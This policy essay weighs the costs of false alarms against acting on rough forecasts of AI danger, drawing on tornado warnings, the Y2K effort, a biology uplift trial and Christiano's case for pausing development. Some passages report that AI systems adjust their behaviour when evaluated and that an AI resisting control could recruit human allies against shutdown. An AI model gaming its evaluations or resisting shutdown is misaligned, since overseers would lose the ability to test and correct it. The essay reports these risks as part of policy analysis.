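In December 2000, Australia stopped accepting blood from anyone who had spent six months or more in the UK between 1980 and 1996. Officials feared that transfusions could spread variant CJD, a fatal brain disease that people had caught from infected beef. The fear was reasonable, and British doctors later found a few cases spread by transfusion. But the disease killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, far below the worst predictions, and Australia never recorded a case. Australia lifted the ban in July 2022, and its blood service expected more than 50,000 extra donations a year as a result. If the ban prevented that many donations every year, Australia lost half a million donations for each decade the ban was unnecessary.

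It is hard to identify the year the ban became unnecessary, because the disease can take decades to appear. Officials also had little reason to lift the ban quickly. They would have taken the blame if a single patient had caught the disease afterward, while nobody could name a patient who had suffered because the ban excluded a donor.

Unlike a stockpile, which a government pays for once, a rule imposes costs every year until someone repeals it. Ministers estimating the cost of a false alarm should therefore consider how long a measure is likely to last as well as its annual cost. A ban on publishing the weights of certain AI models might cost little in its first year, when few developers want to publish such models, but it would cost much more if it still applied ten years later, when everyone regarded those models as ordinary.

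### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The best evidence on trust comes from tornadoes, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%.

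They found that false alarms affected tornado casualties about as much as warning lead time did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by issuing warnings either more or less readily. If it issued them more readily, distrust would cancel the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

Casualty figures do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. To find out, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews with households within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Their estimates imply that where the official share of warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that someone had sheltered instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

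People had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of these places more than half of the warnings had been false. People's impression of the frequency also didn't predict what they did, though it ought to matter more than the official figure if distrust causes people to stay put. The study compared only 17 places, so some other difference between them could explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urged significant caution.

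Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to the record of warnings in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say that they had acted on a warning, and the margin of error makes an effect as large as the one in the telephone study unlikely. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess later warnings. Respondents mainly reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm.

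This survey has weaknesses too. Around 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false, which left fewer accurate counties for comparison. People may also overstate how readily they obey warnings. The casualty study deserves some weight because deaths are harder to misreport. Together, the three studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings in some places, but not that people stop responding altogether.

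People sometimes stop responding after repeated false alarms. In the American town of Carnation, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm went off and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, who has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people there in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings were false. Since 2012 the Weather Service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. It now issues fewer, but it also misses more tornadoes and gives less notice.

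### The experiment with road salt

A laboratory experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to manage a town's roads through a series of winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer program advised some participants to salt when the chance of frost reached 10%, which produced many false alarms, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%.

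In one experiment, more false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the effect was statistically significant but moderate. But Lim and colleagues list the experiment among those that found no effect, because lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be right if a large increase in false alarms damages trust while a small reduction does little to restore it.

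People may stop following good advice based on the 20% threshold. In an earlier version of the task, the program recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature fell to freezing on 17 of them. Participants gave up on the advice after an average of three nights, even though it would have saved them money in the long run. A warning system that uses the correct threshold for a cheap precaution will mostly produce false alarms, and its users may conclude that it is broken.

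People made better decisions when the forecast gave the chance of frost alongside the advice. A road manager who was told "30% chance of frost" has less reason to feel misled if the night is mild than one who was only told "salt the roads".

Nobody has measured the same effect for warnings about AI. It could be larger, because tornado warnings are so common that people rarely remember a particular one, whereas GPT-2 is still notorious after seven years. It could also be smaller, because the audience for AI warnings includes officials whose job is to read the evidence, and they may be more forgiving of false alarms than households that get tornado warnings.

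### Biology: false alarm or premature warning?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent. Both companies called the safeguards a precaution and said they had no definitive evidence of the danger. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests. These filters use computing power and can obstruct legitimate biologists.

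A trial that summer tested part of what the companies feared. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

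The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and what subject experts and superforecasters predicted.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
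| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but five people succeeded without it and four with it. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the researchers think novices may lack the knowledge to spot such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

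This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped a little, or not at all, but they probably did not triple the chance of success.

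The researchers had also made sure the models' safety filters, the companies' main precaution, were off. The results therefore give some idea of what novices could have achieved with unfiltered models in mid-2025. The results do not show what a more skilled group could have done, and the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

The precautions of 2025 thus guarded against an ability that the models probably had only in a weak form. Whether the warning was false or premature depends on what later models can do. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

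This suggests the warning was premature, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an attacker with money and trained staff is not a novice. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether the original fear has come true. Until then, the developers, like the house owner on 15 December, have taken a precaution without knowing whether they will need it.

If the warning was premature, the developers ran their filters for a year or so before they were needed, so the filters were already working when stronger models arrived. If it was a false alarm, the filters inconvenienced biologists for no benefit. Critics who cite the trial to show that the safeguards were pointless are assuming a false alarm based on models that developers have since replaced.

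### When nothing happens

False alarms are hard to count because outsiders can rarely switch a precaution off to see what it was preventing. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or the action may have worked.

People still argue about this in the case of the year-2000 computer problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on finding and fixing the fault. Scattered failures occurred when the date came, but no disaster. One of the worst was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

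The economist John Quiggin has argued that most of the spending was unnecessary. Countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy and Russia, had few serious failures, and so did small firms that had done almost nothing. He thinks many organisations could have repaired faults as they appeared. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem in Britain, replies that engineers found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious damage. Countries that spent less also relied less on computers, and could use corrected software that others had paid for.

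Quiggin's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but the countries were too different for it to settle the argument. Both men may well be right about different systems. The faults in banks and power companies may have justified the expense, while a small shop could have waited to fix its till until it printed the wrong date.

Swine flu is easier to judge. About four in five Americans did not get the vaccine, and the virus did not spread among them, so vaccination cannot explain why there was no pandemic.

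For AI, this is a reason to judge a warning by whether the capability appeared rather than whether anyone was harmed. A developer's filters may prevent an attack, but testers can still find out whether the model could have carried it out. A forecaster who predicts when a capability will appear can therefore be proved wrong even if every precaution works, while one who predicts only "serious harm" can always claim that the precautions prevented it.

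### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Some critics think governments should not base costly measures on estimates of extreme AI risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer would, because nothing like it has happened before. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The median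 for superforecasters was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But very small probabilities make up so little of the record that the two would have almost identical scores. If ε is the lowest figure the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is on the order of

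1/ε⁴

under one common scoring rule. With ε at 1%, that is about 100 million forecasts. Under another common rule it is 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety or take up forecasting. They say there may also be reasons the estimates are too low, but leave these out because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is limits on publishing AI models, which would make people who benefit from open models worse off.

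The usual reply is that doing nothing also depends on an estimate. A government that refuses to prepare in the worked example is acting as if the chance of onset were below 12.5%, even if it never writes down a number. If an estimate of 20% is indefensible, so is one of 2%. In a comment on the essay, a reader raised a similar objection to its claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, asking how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

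This reply shows that uncertainty does not by itself favour inaction. It doesn't refute the argument about freedom, which concerns who should have to prove their case and would still apply if everyone's estimates were equally poor. That argument is strongest against measures that impose a definite loss on particular people, such as a ban on open models. It is weaker if the danger falls on people who never agreed to it, since they can also claim that others are imposing a risk on them without proof.

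There is less disagreement about measures that would do little harm if the alarm were false. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One suggested addition is that these policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, and recommends that policymakers use other ways of handling uncertainty alongside probabilities.

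The objection also applies less to forecasts of dangerous capabilities than to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also want more studies of what people can do with AI in realistic conditions, and the biology trial was one. But its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4.

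## Should a government act, prepare or wait on a rough forecast?

The results of the biology trial can still inform later decisions. A government that expects more evidence of this kind has a reason to avoid steps it can't undo until that evidence arrives. The reason is stronger the more the government would learn by waiting and the less it would lose through the delay.

### The value of waiting

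Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this reason in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural area that people could either preserve or develop. Development is permanent, while preserving the area this year leaves the choice open for next year, when people will know more about what each use is worth. They showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits is too favourable to development, because it ignores the value of being able to act on what people learn. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

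Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose, for illustration, that publication brings a benefit of 4 units in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model is harmless and brings another 20, and a 20% chance that it helps attackers and causes a loss of 60. Publishing today has an expected value of 4 + 16 − 12, or 8, which is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal which kind of model it is, the developer could wait and publish only a harmless one. Waiting has an expected value of 80% of 20, or 16, because it gives up the benefit of 4 but avoids the expected loss of 12.

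People who favour restrictions often overlook that a restriction can be hard to reverse too. Australia took more than 21 years to lift its ban on blood donors who had lived in Britain. Suppose the only way to delay publication is for parliament to ban it, and the ban might stay in force even after tests show that the model is harmless. If nobody ever lifts the ban, the delay is worth nothing, and the government should have allowed publication at once. A ban lifted on time is worth 16 and immediate publication is worth 8, so the ban is better only if the chance of lifting it on time is above 50%. A ban that expires automatically after a year is much more likely to end on time, so an expiry date can make an otherwise bad ban worthwhile.

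Publishing a model's weights is still harder to reverse than passing a law, since parliament can repeal a law. That favours a short delay in publication in doubtful cases. It is a weaker argument for a long delay, because the lost benefits grow each year while there is usually less left to learn.

### When to prepare partially

Money spent on protection is also hard to recover, so waiting has some value when a government prepares for a danger, just as it does when a government restricts a technology. In the power grid example, the prospect of a perfect late test raised the threshold for full preparation from 12.5% to 15.4%. If p is the chance of onset, waiting has an expected cost of 85p, because the late response costs 15 and leaves a loss of 70. Full preparation has an expected cost of 10 + 20p, which is lower than 85p when p is above 15.4%.

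Suppose the government can also prepare partially, rather than only fully or not at all, by storing spare transformers, training repair crews and passing a law that gives it emergency powers. This costs 2 and does nothing by itself, but it cuts the loss that remains after a late response from 70 to 40. The expected cost is 2 + 55p. Partial preparation is better than waiting when 30p is more than 2, or p is above 6.7%. Full preparation is better than partial preparation when 35p is more than 8, or p is above 22.9%.

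| Chance of onset | Cost of waiting | Cost of partial preparation | Cost of full preparation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 10.8 | Wait |
| 10% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 | Prepare partially |
| 20% | 17.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | Prepare partially |
| 28% | 23.8 | 17.4 | 15.6 | Prepare fully |

The middle band is wide enough that some people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the response. A minister who thinks the chance of onset is 7% and one who thinks it is 22% differ by a factor of three, yet both should prepare partially. An early forecast is now also useful to the sceptic who started at 3%, because an alarm raises his estimate to just under 10%, which is too low to justify full preparation but high enough to justify cheaper, partial preparation. Most rough forecasts of AI capabilities are too imprecise to justify a single expensive response, but many are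 good enough to place a government in a band this wide.

The band in which partial preparation makes sense narrows as its cost rises. At a cost of about 4.6 the band disappears, and the government should either wait or prepare fully. The band also depends on the late test, because spare transformers and trained crews help only if the government knows when to use them. If the test misses three onsets in ten, partial preparation makes sense only between 9.5% and 16.5%. Above that, the government should prepare fully and rely less on the test. Officials who doubt that developers' tests would detect a dangerous ability therefore have a reason to act earlier and more thoroughly.

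### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn more just because time passes. Economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about whether this is true of the dangers of AI, and the best policy depends on the answer.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman kept the assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors of an economy decide when to replace an old technology with a more productive one that may be capable of causing a disaster. Nobody knows whether it is, or when a disaster would come, so each year without one makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe. A disaster does more damage if more sectors have switched, and some of them cannot switch back. They found that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and then faster. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's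 productivity, society should adopt a technology that improves more quickly more slowly, because people have more to lose if they are committed to it when a disaster comes. Firms that don't pay for all the harm adopt it too soon. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps, but generally doesn't fully correct this, because the technology is more dangerous in some sectors than in others.

In Joshua Gans's model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), regulators discover harms by seeing AI in use, so they learn nothing by waiting. Faster adoption is then generally the better policy, because regulators find harms sooner and can respond. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology once a harm appears, so it is weakest for models whose weights have been published.

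Both models may be right about different dangers. Developers learnt about many of the tricks that get chatbots to ignore their safeguards only after millions of people had tried. But testers can measure an AI system's hacking skill before its release, and the biology trial measured what novices could do in a laboratory without releasing anything dangerous. Testing lets a government learn without waiting passively or exposing the public, although the breach of Hugging Face shows that testing can also cause harm.

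*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and cannot later scale it back. What people know about the technology depends on how widely the firm has deployed it and how much time has passed. Some side effects become visible only at a large scale after a long time.

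The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it keeps a larger share of the gains than it bears of the losses. If it kept all of a gain of 10 but suffered only 2 of a loss of 10, it would carry on until the chance of the loss exceeded 83%, whereas society should stop once that chance exceeds 50%.

Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy with the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knew and however lopsided its interests were. The regulator could tax the technology, cap it, or combine the two in complicated ways. The best policy was a ceiling on scale that rises over time and that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. She sets it by working out how fast she would expand the technology if she controlled it and had only her own evidence. No policy can guarantee a better result than she would get that way, because the firm may know nothing that she doesn't. The ceiling never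 gives a worse result either. If the firm stays below it, it probably has bad news or wants to wait for more evidence, and a firm with so little to lose has no reason to be more cautious than society would want.

The ceiling also has an advantage that matters for any promise about AI. If the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the ceiling is the only policy with this guarantee that is "time-consistent", meaning that no other policy ever becomes clearly better for the regulator. Under other policies, she may announce a rule and later no longer want to enforce it. A firm that foresees this can change its behaviour to influence the next rule.

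For AI, such a ceiling might allow a developer to offer a new model to 10,000 customers in the first month and a million in the fourth, unless incident reports gave cause for concern. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this a "speed limit", which is slightly misleading because a firm below the ceiling may jump straight up to it. They note that slower scaling also gives people time to make the technology safer, and that the same kind of ceiling is still the best policy when their model includes this benefit. But the model has only one firm and no foreign rival, and its regulator can measure the technology's scale exactly and enforce the ceiling perfectly. A real regulator would need staff and legal powers to do this, which take years to acquire.

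### Low-regret measures

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" the automation of AI research. A government can begin to acquire these tools before it decides how fast AI should spread. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assessed the request for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so they looked for low-regret measures, which cost little or are worth their cost even if the danger never arrives.

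They set five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or clearly useful even if AI never automates its own research. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries, or create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

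One of the 23 proposals would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. Another would spend $80 million a year adding genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, patients and sewage, to detect new diseases. Together they would cost each American about 50 cents a year. The disease monitoring would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, because it could also detect natural epidemics while there are only a few cases.

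Under a third proposal, government and industry would jointly develop ways to check what other people's AI computers are doing. For example, a meter could record a data centre's power use, which would indicate what kind of work its computers were doing without revealing the data. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on such tools. The Institute for Progress argues that without these tools, an international agreement would need intrusive inspections or closed data centres, so an attempt to slow only the most dangerous research could end up stopping everything.

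The case for starting early is perhaps clearest in biology. According to the Institute, attackers mainly lack information and practical skill, which AI can supply. AI does much less to speed up defence, which needs factories, stockpiles and equipment. If both sides begin when a capable model appears, the attackers will probably be ready first. The Institute acknowledges that AI's measured help to novices was not significant in mid-2025, but it still wants defences built because they take so long.

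Some of the 23 proposals are less obviously low-regret. For example, the Institute recommends tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, to extend America's lead over China. These controls may be good policy, but a government could easily regret them, because exporters would lose sales whether or not AI ever automated its own research, and China might retaliate.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies a similar idea to regulation. It recommends that governments hire experts, collect information and acquire flexible powers now, but avoid heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and AI companies very little. It also recommends legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a statute can be amended, which would help with rules that rely on an outdated measure such as training computation. A later government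 could use the flexible powers for something else, and this risk motivates the Institute's fifth criterion.

Low-regret measures may also be inadequate. In the grid example, a government that puts the chance of onset at 30% has an expected cost of 18.5 if it prepares partially and 16 if it prepares fully. Politicians can agree on cheap measures fairly easily and may then feel they have dealt with the problem, but they should still ask what they would do if the estimate rose.

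### Triggers agreed in advance

A government could respond to a rough forecast by setting a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off a stated response. For example, a legislature could decide now that developers must move a model's weights to a more secure facility once independent testers show that the model can take over a well-defended network. Officials then won't have to start the debate from scratch when testers find that capability.

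Sarma and colleagues argue that policies on different subjects should wait for different evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody has sold it. Policies for workers can mostly follow observed changes in jobs and wages. But support for research, computing infrastructure and technical talent should continue regardless of forecasts, because research programmes take years to mature and repeatedly stopping and restarting them is expensive.

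That is a sensible rule for when to use a security measure, but it would be a poor one for when to build it. Most of the warnings about AI network attacks came too late for a government to pass a law or train inspectors. Sarma and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared is much worse than building a testing centre too soon. They similarly point out that even if help for displaced workers can wait until they lose their jobs, setting up the system to deliver it takes years of legislative and administrative work.

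The natural solution is to decide separately when to build something and when to use it, as Neustadt and Fineberg recommended for the swine flu vaccine. A rough forecast is often good enough for the first decision, and the government can wait for a late, more precise estimate to make the second.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should be automatic. They suggest concrete signs that should make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But they point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to remain difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, and then argue about what it means when a model crosses it.

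This is a fair objection to a rule that nobody can override. A trigger that leads only to a meeting has the opposite problem. As a compromise, legislators could make the response begin automatically but let a minister cancel it if she publishes her reasons. She would then have to justify inaction, whereas normally the people who want to act have to make their case.

A trigger that depends on a single test can also fail if the model detects that it is being tested. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, that systems are already adjusting their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to want. A government could reduce this risk by adding other triggers, such as a serious incident or a confirmed theft of model weights.

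### A pledge that did not last

Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if the people who agreed to it later change their minds. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

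The pledge was not time-consistent, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's sense. Anthropic gave up nothing by making it in 2023, when the models were far from the threshold. As they came closer, Anthropic faced the prospect of stopping while its rivals carried on, and it could release itself from the promise by rewriting its document. A reasonable defence of the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the remaining leaders will be less careful, but this was just as true in 2023. A government that had relied on the pledge in its plans would have lost that protection just as the models were becoming dangerous.

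Companies have been more likely to follow through when a trigger called for a milder response. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted access to Astra. These steps placed some burden on the companies, but neither had to stop developing models while its competitors continued. It is hard to generalise from so few cases, but they suggest that a trigger is more credible if the response is modest and applies to every competitor, and if the people it binds cannot change it alone.

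The Institute for Progress proposes a response of this milder kind. CAISI would write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computers out of the riskiest research and into safety work, stronger public defences or wider use of existing models. Even then, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Companies would find this shift easier to accept than a halt, but inspectors would find it harder to check, because they would have to know what the computers were working on as well as whether they were running. The Institute leaves the thresholds for CAISI to work out and doesn't yet want anyone to commit to a particular set.

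### Slowing now to be able to stop later

Paul Christiano thinks preparation of this kind will come too late unless development slows first. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI centre from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He made this argument in three public lectures and a long interview in November 2026.

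Paul Christiano expects AI to take over much of AI research and speed it up dramatically. He puts the chance that someone will build superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the lectures, he said that developing AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover "something like a coin flip". He added that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any such number, so it can only be a subjective opinion.

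Christiano argues for slowing down now because a company might not be able to slow down later. Suppose that during this acceleration, a company's staff see signs that they are losing control of a very powerful model. They would want to stop and investigate. But AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state, so someone might steal the model or the methods for making it while they investigated. The company would then be racing against a thief with the same model and possibly fewer scruples, and stopping would let the thief get ahead. Christiano also doubts that companies assess risks well enough to notice the danger in time.

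A government might find it just as hard to step in. Gibbs reports that Christiano thinks an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit existing conflicts. If officials tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power.

Christiano therefore wants the companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Like Arrow and Fisher, he argues for keeping options open, but the option he fears losing permanently is the ability to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls that ability "capability restraint" and says safe development depends on it, on progress in safety research and on the ability to evaluate risk. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, wants people to work out now how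 a slowdown would operate, so that a plan is ready when politicians want one. A government could follow either Carlsmith or Todd without slowing anything yet. Christiano adds that the plan will not work if AI advances faster than the security the plan depends on.

Whether he is right depends on how long companies need to secure their models and how soon they might need to stop development. If they need 18 months and might need to stop in 12, a six-month pause now would close the gap. If they need only six months, they can do the work while development continues. Gan's model gives some independent support for pausing early, though it too assumes a high risk.

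The probability matters as much as the timing. Christiano's estimate of one in three is well above the point at which full preparation became the best choice in the grid example. That threshold does not carry over, because the downsides of pausing AI research are very different from those of protecting a grid, but anyone who shares his estimate would probably find low-regret measures inadequate. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could accept all of his reasoning about theft and still reject the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about subjective estimates of extreme risk apply to both numbers.

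### The case against slowing

A pause delays the benefits of better AI along with the dangers. The Institute for Progress cites faster economic growth and cures for diseases, and concludes that governments should not decide lightly to slow progress. Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, obstruct people who use AI for defence, and discourage research. They note that these losses are easy to underrate because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never tried to make. They also worry that fear of catastrophe could justify almost unlimited precautions.

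The other main objection is that Chinese developers could catch up if the US government slowed only American companies. The Institute estimates that they are about eight months behind, so with a pause longer than that, America might lose its lead and much of its influence over how other countries develop AI. Christiano himself sees risks in holding back from using AI systems when rivals use them, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). An international agreement would avoid this problem, but the tools to verify one are not ready.

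Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up, even during a substantial pause, and is more concerned about theft. This view has some merit, because during a pause, developers who train their models on American models' answers would have fewer new models to copy. But these developers also do their own research, and nobody knows how much a pause would slow them down.

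Agreement may also be easier than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries, could probably slow AI development if they all agreed to. He thinks governments should slow the race now. He also finds that company heads want to take only steps that the others would take too, which was the problem with Anthropic's pledge.

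Some of the evidence has changed since the Institute made its recommendations in August. It could then cite Epoch AI's tests, which showed no recent acceleration in AI progress, and it used a doubling time of about seven months for software skills. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that progress there has become much faster, at least on tasks that are easy to check. These findings make Christiano's timing more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether developers would lose control.

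A practical objection to his proposal is that the pause may never end. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably impossible to protect a model's weights from a foreign state once the model is running in commercial data centres around the world, and that a company has at best some chance of protecting a model it uses only internally. If companies may not resume until their models are secure, and security against a state is impossible, the pause would become permanent. A legislature could instead make the pause expire after, say, a year unless it votes for an extension. The pause might then end before the weights were safe, but the companies would have had a year to work on security, and legislators would know much more about whether the acceleration was continuing.

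## Is it worth paying for better forecasts?

Legislators who agreed to a one-year pause would want the best possible forecasts before it ended. But the money spent on forecasts could instead train repair crews or protect a power grid. In the grid example, catching 80% of onsets instead of 70%, without raising more false alarms, would save the government another 0.7 units on average. Cutting the cost of early preparation from 10 units to 8 would save it 0.5, because the government prepares early in only a quarter of cases. If each improvement cost 0.6 units, only the better forecasts would be worth the money.

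This comparison covers only the use of forecasts to choose what to do. A government can also use a forecast to decide when to act, or to persuade other people to act. A more accurate forecast may be worth a lot for one of these purposes and nothing for the others.

### A funder with two possible dates

In 2022, Tristan Cook modelled how fast a philanthropic funder should spend to make it more likely that the arrival of general AI goes well. Each year she decides how much to spend on research and on getting its results adopted, and how much to invest for later. If she spends too slowly, general AI arrives while most of her money is unspent, but if she spends too fast, she gives up the returns that would have let her do more later.

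She is unsure which of two forecasts to believe. The short one has a median of 2027, with a 50% chance that general AI arrives between 2025 and 2030. The medium one has a median of 2039 and a 50% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2060. Cook calculated the best spending plan for each forecast, then worked out how well each plan would do if the other forecast were right. He measured success as the chance that general AI goes well, with later years counting for less.

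| | Plan for short timelines | Plan for medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Short forecast is right | 0.213 | 0.178 |
| Medium forecast is right | 0.127 | 0.172 |

Switching to the right plan therefore raises the result from 0.178 to 0.213 if timelines are short, a gain of 20%, and from 0.127 to 0.172 if they are medium, a gain of 35%. The summary at the top of Cook's post instead gives 40% for the first switch and 20% for the second. These figures are probably swapped, since the table and his discussion both show that the largest gains go to people who wrongly believe in short timelines.

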